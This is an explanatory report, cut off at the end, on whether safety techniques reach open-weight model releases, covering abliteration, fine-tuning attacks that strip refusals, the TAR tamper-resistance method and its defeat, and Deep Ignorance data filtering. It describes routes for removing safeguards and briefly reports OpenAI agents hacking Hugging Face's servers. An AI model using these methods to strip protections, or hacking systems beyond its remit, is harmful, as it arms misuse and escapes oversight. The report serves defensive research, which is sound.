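# Do alignment and safeguard techniques reach developers who release model weights?

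## Open weights and what adopting safety research means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba's Qwen team, Google and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, though some of them keep other models closed. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because its developer can keep the training data and code private.

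Researchers use alignment and safeguard techniques to make models behave as people intend and to keep them from helping with serious harm. Much of this research developed around closed models, whose developers keep control after release. A developer who publishes weights gives up that control, so it matters where in the system a protection sits and who can remove it.

### What a downloader can do

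A downloader can run the model offline, train it further on new examples (fine-tuning), compress it for a smaller machine, merge it with another model, edit its parameters directly and publish the result. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, lists several benefits of open weights: users need not send data to the provider, the provider cannot alter or retire the model, and safety researchers can study its internals. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, OpenAI agents hacked the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the company used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

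Developers also cannot recall model weights once they have released them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper appeared, and OpenAI cannot roll back those copies. A developer can stop distributing a model or offer a safer replacement, but this only slows the spread of the old one.

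The developer also cannot see what people do with the copies, because a model running on somebody's own computer sends no data back. CBS News reports that when Anthropic discovered people were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees.

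People disagree about how open weights affect safety overall. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that he doubted open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

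### Three places for a protection

Developers can build protections into the model's trained behaviour, its training data, or the service around it. Suppose someone asks for a procedure to grow a dangerous virus. With refusal training, the developer has taught the model, after its main training, to decline such requests. With data filtering, the developer has removed hazardous virology from the training data, so the model can give little help even if it answers. A service-level filter is separate software on the developer's servers, often a guard model (a classifier that screens inputs and outputs), and it can block the exchange whatever the main model would have done.

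| Protection | On the developer's service | Downloaded and unchanged | Downloaded and tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour (refusal) | The model declines | The model declines | The model answers |
| Knowledge absent from the weights | Any answer is poor | Any answer is poor | Any answer stays poor until someone supplies the missing material |
| Service-level filter | The filter blocks the request | No filter | No filter |

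Two cells in that table need qualification. Some developers release a filter with the main model in the form of a guard model, but it is a separate file that the downloader can choose not to run. Missing knowledge is also a weaker barrier when users can supply the information themselves. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when given the relevant textbook or paper.

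The first two rows differ because refusal training changes whether a model answers but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much hazardous knowledge the refusals block. The toolkit multiplies a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by the share of harmful requests it complies with, then repeats the calculation after removing the safeguards. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 70% of the test correctly and complies with 10% of harmful requests scores 0.07. If it complies with every request after the safeguards are removed, it scores 0.70, although its knowledge of biology is the same.

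### Tampering and how common it has become

Tampering means changing a downloaded model, by further training or by editing its parameters or internal states, so that its safeguards fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* estimates that this takes only dozens of training examples and a few minutes, even against fine-tuning methods designed to resist it. By Casper and colleagues' reading of the literature, tamper-resistant safeguards have so far withstood only a few hundred steps of retraining when independent teams attacked them. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a cleverly worded prompt that gets past a model's refusals without altering the model. Jailbreaks also work on closed models, whose developers can respond to them.

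The form of tampering that has spread fastest is abliteration, an edit to the weights that removes the model's tendency to refuse. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the edit is based on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request. Free tools now automate the edit, so people without any expertise can do it, or they can download a copy that somebody else has altered.

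NPR reported in May 2026, in an article that WXXI News carried as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000 under the same word. Other counts seem inconsistent with these because they come from different searches. Casper (2025), in a November 2025 talk titled *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, gave about 7,000 for "uncensored" and "abliterated" together, and Stokel-Walker gave more than 6,500 across three tags in July 2026. NPR's two figures are the best ones for measuring growth. All of these figures count uploads and don't measure how many people use the models or for what. Law enforcement agencies and security researchers have legitimate uses for models that never refuse.

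The behaviour of the altered copies is clearer. In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist use cases. Full refusals made up 57% of all responses. Two open models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, and Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 the company took down a model advertised by its maker for offensive hacking. Similar models stayed up. A takedown also does not remove copies that people already have.

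### Misuse and ordinary use are separate problems

Safety work on an open-weight model is largely wasted if its only purpose is to stop a determined person from getting a harmful answer. Refusal training in downloadable weights delays that person by only minutes.

Most safety training also serves users who have no reason to remove it, such as a hospital that summarises notes with an open model or a student who uses one as a tutor. They depend on the model to be honest, to avoid flattering them into bad decisions, and to respond sensibly to someone in distress. Developers instil much of this behaviour through preference training, which pushes a model towards answers that people or other models rate as better. The effects are stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them. The GPT-4o episode showed that a model can fail these users even when nobody has tampered with it.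 Had OpenAI released that model with open weights, every downloaded copy would have kept the fault until its owner replaced it. If anything, this makes alignment before release more important for open models than for closed ones.

Even safeguards that anyone can switch off do some good in open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute says that filters shipped beside a model guard against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and give other companies something to build into their products. But Casper and colleagues point to studies in which harmless fine-tuning, with no intent to remove safeguards, also brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. A firm that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore weaken the safeguards without noticing.

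So the question of whether a safeguard survives in open weights needs separate answers for copies that people leave alone and copies that someone has attacked.

### How far behind the open models are

The stakes depend on what the models can do. Open models are months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies with the measure. If they were years behind, an attacker would gain little from altering them.

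Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

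In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one nearly seven months older in simulated attacks on whole networks. The Institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warns that the 2026 result is not evidence about other capabilities, and that its set-up probably underrated the open models slightly. Refusals hardly hindered the testers. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different cyber index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

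*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent and lower figure. It compares the day each open model's weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was then 177 days behind. These figures come from one author using one index. Like the other estimates, they cover only released models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

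Most of these estimates fall between three and seven months. It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. The Institute's cyber tests suggest that it is, but Epoch's general index does not. Defenders can use the lag to prepare while the most capable systems still run behind filters and account checks.

### From a published paper to a protected copy

Between a research result and a safer downloaded model lie several steps, and a technique can stop at any of them:

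- **Published.** Researchers describe the technique and report how well it worked, often on small models.
- **Tested by a developer.** A company tries it on its own models. It may drop the technique at this point, for instance because the model loses too much general ability.
- **Used in a release.** The company applies it to a model whose weights it then publishes.
- **Documented.** The company describes what it did in a model card or technical report, the papers that normally accompany a release, in enough detail for outsiders to judge.
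- **Still effective in downloaded copies.** Someone with the weights confirms that the protection works, in the unchanged model and then under tampering.

Adoption means documented use in a released model. A technique can count as adopted even if it stops working once someone retrains the model. A developer may also filter its data carefully without reporting it, so people benefit but outsiders can't tell that the technique was used. Developers may also document filters that run on their hosted service, but these have no effect on downloaded copies because they aren't part of the model.

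### What developers reported in 2025

Casper and colleagues provide the best baseline for adoption in a March 2026 paper. They sort the technical safeguards that are distinctly relevant to open weights into five classes, and they checked popular models' documents for information about each. Their sample covers the ten organisations that had released foundation models in 2025 and had the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October that year. From each, they chose the most downloaded model or family.

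| Class of safeguard | What it involves | Models that report it, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Keeping hazardous material out of the training data | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | Training meant to make harmful retraining costly, or to suppress knowledge already learned | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | Testing the model after deliberately modifying it for harm | 1 |
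| Staged deployment | Giving limited access first and watching for problems before full release | 0 |
| Provenance and forensics | Watermarks and other ways to identify a model and trace its descendants | 0 |

The six developers differed in how much they wrote about data curation. IBM gave it a dedicated section in its Granite-3.3 report. OpenAI (gpt-oss), NVIDIA (Nemotron-Nano) and Microsoft (Phi-4) each wrote a paragraph, while Alibaba (Qwen3) and Google (Gemma 3) wrote between one and three sentences. The researchers found no mention of it for DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 or the two remaining models. Some of these accounts concern the later stages of training, but the evidence for durable protection is about filtering data at the start. In work by the UK AI Security Institute with EleutherAI and Oxford, that kind of filtering resisted harmful retraining more than ten times better than defences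 added afterwards. Only gpt-oss had a tampering evaluation, for which OpenAI published a separate paper. The record was no better for image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Developers mention data curation for safety for two of the six in the table, and report nothing else for any of them.

These counts cover only what developers reported. Casper and colleagues state that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and they did not judge whether the reported measures worked. They offer three possible explanations for the gaps: developers are not using the techniques, they are using them without saying so, or effective versions do not yet exist. The third explanation fits tamper-resistant training well, since independent teams have quickly broken the published methods. It is much less convincing for tampering evaluations. In his 2025 talk, Casper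 described "a big adoption gap" for these evaluations, since research had already shown that the attacks work. Casper and colleagues also write that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open weights.

The survey also excludes standard refusal training, content filters and tests based only on a model's answers, because these either apply equally to closed models or are trivial to disable. It mentions guard models released by Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA only in a footnote. A row of "no mention" is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves when run unmodified. The sample of ten also omits Meta, Mistral and Moonshot, and it predates the models that led the open-weight rankings in late 2026.

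## Training that resists tampering: the TAR method

None of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' survey reported training a model to resist tampering, although researchers had already designed methods for doing so. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR is a round of extra training that a developer would run before publishing a model's weights. The team came from several universities and research groups, including the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2025.

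The researchers argued that developers have a legal reason to make their models resist tampering. Under negligence law, companies must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a developer could be liable if its model is easy to customise for serious harm.

TAR is designed for an attacker with limited resources who has the full weights and can fine-tune them. It assumes the attacker won't spend a large fraction of the model's original training cost, because at that price they could train an unprotected model of their own. TAR is not designed to stop jailbreaks.

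### How the training works

TAR rehearses attacks during training. It borrows from meta-learning, in which researchers look for starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. TAR looks for the opposite: starting weights from which a model learns a harmful task badly. The procedure for hazardous knowledge has four stages:

1. The developer installs an ordinary safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues used random mapping, which trains the model so that hazardous text produces random-looking activity inside it, while it continues to handle ordinary text as before.
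2. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model, usually on hazardous text, for 64 steps. A step is one update of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples. This is the inner loop.
3. At several points along the attack, the developer measures how the altered model behaves on hazardous text that the attack did not use.
4. The developer goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them in the direction that would have left the attacked model safer. The same adjustment includes a correction to preserve ordinary ability. This is the outer loop, and the team ran it 750 times.

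The training searches for weights that make the following expression as small as possible:

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} T\big(a_k(\theta)\big) + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, R(\theta)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $a_k(\theta)$ for the weights after simulated attack number $k$.
- $K$ is the number of simulated attacks, so dividing the sum by $K$ gives the average over them.
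- $T$, the tamper-resistance loss, is a penalty that is low when the attacked model is still safe on the hazardous text kept back from the attacks.
- $R$ is a penalty that grows as the model loses ordinary ability.
- $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set how much each penalty counts. The team used 4 and 1 for biology and cybersecurity, and 3 and 1 for chemistry.

The penalty for lost ability has two parts:

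$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( P(\theta, x_i) + \big\lVert h(\theta, x_i) - h(\theta_0, x_i) \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are passages of ordinary text, and $P$ is the usual error in predicting the next word. The second part is a penalty that grows as $h(\theta, x_i)$, the model's internal activity on a passage, moves further from what it was before the outer loop began, when the weights were $\theta_0$.

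For a model with billions of parameters, it is impractical to calculate exactly how a small change in the starting weights would alter the result of a 64-step attack. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. It computes the change that would help the attacked model and applies that change to the original model.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss matters a great deal. An earlier method tried to maximise the attacker's prediction errors. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model that way, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next word-pieces. At maximum entropy, all 128,256 word-pieces in the attacked model's vocabulary are equally likely to come next, so its writing on the hazardous subject is random.

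The researchers also built a version of TAR that protects refusals. It replaces the entropy loss with a preference-training loss, which rewards the model for still favouring a refusal over a harmful answer after an attack.

### The original results

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had released. The team measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge, but they don't ask for weapon designs. The team measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, leaving out the subjects closest to each hazard.

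Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two in 24 ways each. Attacks lasted 500 steps by default. They differed in their training data, the size of each update, the algorithm that calculated the updates, and whether they changed all the weights or trained a small add-on. The team repeated each attack three times and averaged the results. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score 25.

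| Hazard | Original model | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attacks | Best earlier method, after attacks | General ability, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

The biology result is the most informative because the original model had much more knowledge in that area, which left more for an attacker to recover. Random mapping alone lowered the biology score to 27.3%, but the attacks raised it again to 61.6%, so nearly all the resistance came from the outer loop.

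TAR lowered general ability by 10.6 percentage points on average. A developer can preserve more general ability by accepting less resistance to tampering. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 1 instead of 4, the biology model kept a general score of 62.5%, but its average score after the attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

Some attacks also succeeded, which the averages don't show. TAR gave uneven protection against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common method that trains a small add-on and takes little compute. An earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that combined ordinary and hazardous data, which brought the biology score back to 58.7%. After the researchers added a short version of that attack to the training, the score after the full attack fell to 29.7%. They took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but it also means the protection depends on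 how well the developer anticipated the attack.

The refusal version was much less effective. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful test prompts, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama. Before any tampering, it complied with 31.4%, compared with Llama's 14.7%, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Because most people run models unmodified, these losses outweigh the small gain in tamper resistance.

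The team tested whether honest users could still adapt a protected model. They fine-tuned the biology version on economics texts, and its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous knowledge rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They warn that a user whose data includes material close to the suppressed subject could get a model that performs poorly at everything.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

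Tamirisa and colleagues weakened their claim for TAR between versions of their paper, which they first posted on 1 August 2024. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cite the original claim as resistance to up to 5,000 steps, tested with 28 attacks. The last revision, posted on 10 February 2025, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and reports 26 attacks. The conference version has the same wording and main results.

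Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, had tested TAR in between. They used the TAR team's code to rerun three of that team's attacks, each 1,000 steps long, on the protected biology model the team had published. The only change was that they ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change the order in which the model sees its training examples. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and one recovered a score of about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the score of unprotected Llama, so an attacker could defeat the safeguard by repeating an attack with different seeds.

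Other small changes helped the attacker. Attacks succeeded more reliably with a standard public training program than with the TAR team's own. Adjusting the training schedule made an inconsistent attack work consistently. Fine-tuning on text that the TAR team had classed as safe to keep also recovered much of the biology score, so harmless scientific fine-tuning could weaken the safeguard too.

Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on the TAR model failed. The first few updates were so large that they appeared to damage the model, and the attack never recovered. When the researchers steadied those updates, the attack's error fell smoothly towards zero. The TAR team had found a similar fault in the earlier method, where most of the resistance came at the start.

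Even without tampering, the first published TAR model retained much of the knowledge that training had supposedly removed. It scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions in the standard test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's normal chat format.

### The reply

The TAR team accepted both findings and traced them to mistakes in their own set-up. The ordinary text they had used to preserve general ability contained a lot of biology the model was meant to forget. They cleaned the text and retrained the model. Qi and colleagues confirmed that using the chat format no longer recovered the knowledge.

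The mistake with the random seeds was harder to spot. A widely used software library had replaced the researchers' seeds with its own default, so the test attacks presented their examples in orders already used in training. Once the team corrected this, they too saw the outcome of 1,000-step attacks vary from run to run. The resistance stayed consistent for 500 steps across nearly all their attacks, and they rewrote the results around that number.

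The correction was fair, and the narrower claim is better supported than the original. Qi and colleagues' 1,000-step attacks do not directly refute it. However, an attacker has no reason to stop at step 500, and TAR was already weak against attacks of that length that trained a small add-on. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves say that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but that attackers can eventually get around it.

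### What the protection costs ordinary users

The team's note on these corrections does not address Qi and colleagues' other main finding, about lost ability. The TAR paper had judged general ability mostly by multiple-choice questions. Qi and colleagues gave the corrected model a wider set of tests, scored as percentages:

| Test | Original Llama | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
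| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |

The model often wrote nonsense on these tests. A multiple-choice test can miss this failure because the model only has to favour one letter over three others.

The correction that removed more hazardous knowledge also made the model worse at harmless biology. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is higher for less fluent text. The original Llama scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the corrected one 16.4. One likely cause is that some of the text TAR taught the model to forget was general writing about cell biology, used as a stand-in for text about dangerous biology.

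The model also complied with more harmful requests in general. The corrected version complied with 18.8% of the requests in a collection called HEx-PHI, up from 4.3% for the original Llama. On SORRY-Bench, a similar collection, compliance rose from 22.2% to 32.2%.

Some defences avoid this loss of ability but offer even less protection. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise. It barely affected general ability, with MMLU falling from 46% to 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated RepNoise's published tests with shuffled training data, the worst results at two of the training settings were almost the same as the unprotected model's.

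### Wider tests, and what counts as resistance

A larger comparison, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, February 2026), tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR, using the weights that each defence's inventors had published. The other four defences also disrupt or rehearse attacks on a model's internal activity. One of them, ReFAT, simulates the removal of refusals during training.

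For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings to imitate a patient attacker. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%, because a model too damaged to be useful isn't much of a threat. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most harmful attack, which means the defences had largely failed.

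This is strong evidence against relying on any of these methods to preserve refusals. It is less informative about TAR's main purpose, because Hossain and colleagues measured whether models complied with harmful requests in general, while the goal of TAR's central experiments was to suppress particular knowledge.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML conference paper, questions whether resistance to retraining is the right goal. It covers attacks that leave the weights unchanged and instead manipulate the model's instructions, the opening words of its answer, or its internal activity while it runs. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B (which had safety built into its main training), and a small Llama model with a "self-destructive" safeguard. Harmful responses rose substantially, even where a safeguard was meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. The researchers did not test TAR,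 but its design does not address any of these attacks. The paper recommends that developers test against all of them before release.

Researchers have kept proposing new defences, such as AntiDote, which also uses two nested training loops. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that this family of methods is vulnerable to simple attacks.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Tamirisa and colleagues call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model stays safe across a broad range of strong attacks within a limited budget, and report averages. Qi and colleagues ask whether any attack within the stated limits succeeds. They accept imperfect protection and compare safeguards to household safes, which can be rated to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similar claim about a model, as long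 as the claim specified the tools and the time.

The worst case is the better measure for deliberate misuse. An attacker can try many settings, and one person who succeeds can upload the altered model for everyone else, as people already do with abliterated models. The average is more useful for accidental damage, since most people who fine-tune a model are not trying to break it. Qi and colleagues say that a safeguard that only prevented accidents would still be progress.

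### Why developers have not taken it up

There is no documented case of a major developer releasing a model trained with TAR. The publicly available TAR models are copies of Meta's Llama that the researchers altered themselves. Casper and colleagues' survey is the broadest evidence that developers have not used closely related methods either, but its sample is limited, so it cannot rule out later or unreported use.

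Lack of awareness does not explain every case. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which reports the company's malicious fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss, cites both the TAR paper and Qi and colleagues' critique. The citations show that OpenAI's researchers knew about the method, but not that they tried it.

Training cost is probably a minor obstacle for small models. The TAR team used eight NVIDIA A100 processors, which is little for a company that trains its own models. The cost would grow with model size, and the researchers list the expense of larger models as an unsolved problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about fifteen times the size of the Llama model they used. If each of the 750 rounds runs one 64-step attack, the training includes 48,000 attack steps. Longer simulated attacks would add steps, but the team found that they gave longer-lasting resistance.

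Lost ability is a much stronger reason. Developers compete on mathematics and programming, and a model that falls from 74% to 5% on school mathematics is not commercially viable. The method also makes a model riskier to adapt to scientific work, and the freedom to adapt a model is one of the main reasons to choose open weights. Later versions might reduce these losses, as the milder setting of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ did for general knowledge, but that setting also gave weaker protection.

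A company might accept the slightly worse model that TAR produces if it could then show regulators or a court that criminals could not easily misuse it. It cannot show this, because attackers can get past TAR with more fine-tuning steps or repeated attempts. A developer that believed the safeguard would hold might even release a more dangerous model than it otherwise would have.

These reasons explain why a well-informed developer would leave TAR out of a release, but not why it would skip testing. Hossain and colleagues have published free software that applies TAR and six other defences and then attacks the result, so a developer could check a defence on its own model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which describes FAR.AI's software for measuring what refusals prevent, found no sign in public documents that developers of open models were thoroughly evaluating the risks that remain once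 someone removes the safeguards. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), is a stronger option for developers who want lasting protection.

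## Filtering hazardous biology from training data: Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* tests data filtering, which keeps a model from learning hazardous biology in the first place, whereas TAR is meant to slow a model's relearning of it. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute led the study, with colleagues at both organisations and at Oxford. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data, then tried to teach the filtered models the hazardous biology they had missed.

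### How the filters work

The training data contained hundreds of millions of documents, so even a small amount of compute per document would have added up. The team ran a fast keyword search over every document and used a slower classifier only on those the search flagged.

Deep Ignorance built its keyword list from a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons. The WMDP team had collected them for its work on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge also used in the TAR experiments. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the search flagged any document that contained at least two.

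The classifier was ModernBERT, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from other text. They removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a flagged document stayed in only if it looked clearly harmless.

The strong filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the search flagged. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

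Much of the deleted text was probably harmless, because the team chose to delete too much rather than too little. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms included "coronaviruses", "antimicrobial surfaces" and "bioinformatics", which also appear in everyday medical writing.

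### What the filtered models lost

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filtered models trained on some documents twice to make up for the deleted ones.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology test, so Deep Ignorance uses two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In the other, the model rates each possible answer separately, so it can't compare them. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

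| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering lowered their scores to roughly chance. On multiple choice, they scored about ten points above chance, perhaps because the options still contained some clues.

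Filtering hardly changed general ability, whereas TAR reduced it heavily. The weak filter's average was higher, but nearly all of the gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model. None of these models was strong. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard biology test, and it did not train the models to hold conversations. The results therefore don't establish whether filtering would be as harmless in a leading commercial model.

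### Ten thousand steps of retraining

Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Some versions also included latent adversarial training, which simulates attacks on that activity during training. The researchers left out TAR because it was expensive, was hard to run reliably and damaged the model's general abilities.

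Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. The team then fine-tuned the models on two passes through the full collection of 24,453 papers, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The collection included papers used to write the WMDP questions, so the attacker had almost ideal training material. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with circuit breaking. The TAR team's corrected claim covered only 500 steps, although differences in set-up make step counts hard to compare between papers.

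Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

Filtering worked less well against attacks that manipulate a model's internal activity while it runs. These attacks raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when they rated each answer separately. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better against these attacks than either method alone.

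Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning still costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat that number as the point at which the lost ability returns. They estimate that an attacker would spend about $50 on renting processors for one such attack, and less than $100 in all to reverse the safeguard. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

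### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

The few dozen examples that undo refusal training only change whether a model uses information it has already learned. They can't teach it thousands of facts about virology, so someone attacking a filtered model needs a large body of relevant text and enough training for the model to learn it.

Experiments with medical knowledge show the same difference. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then had that knowledge suppressed through unlearning. When they fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the unlearned model's errors dropped almost immediately, while the filtered models improved more gradually.

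However, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues ran short attacks on the released *Deep Ignorance* models and disputed that the missing information explains the models' resistance to tampering.

Getting data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the cost of computing. The WMDP team spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and his colleagues suggest good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They also say nobody has worked out how the effort spent on such data relates to an attack's success.

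### Information supplied by the user

To measure how far supplied information makes up for missing knowledge, the team wrote 1,000 biology questions from summaries of scientific papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence worked when the team combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

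Deep Ignorance points out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is weaker for a model with search tools that can find and combine many papers, and people increasingly use models this way.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added these versions to the final training stage. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess answers.

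### Which hazards filtering suits

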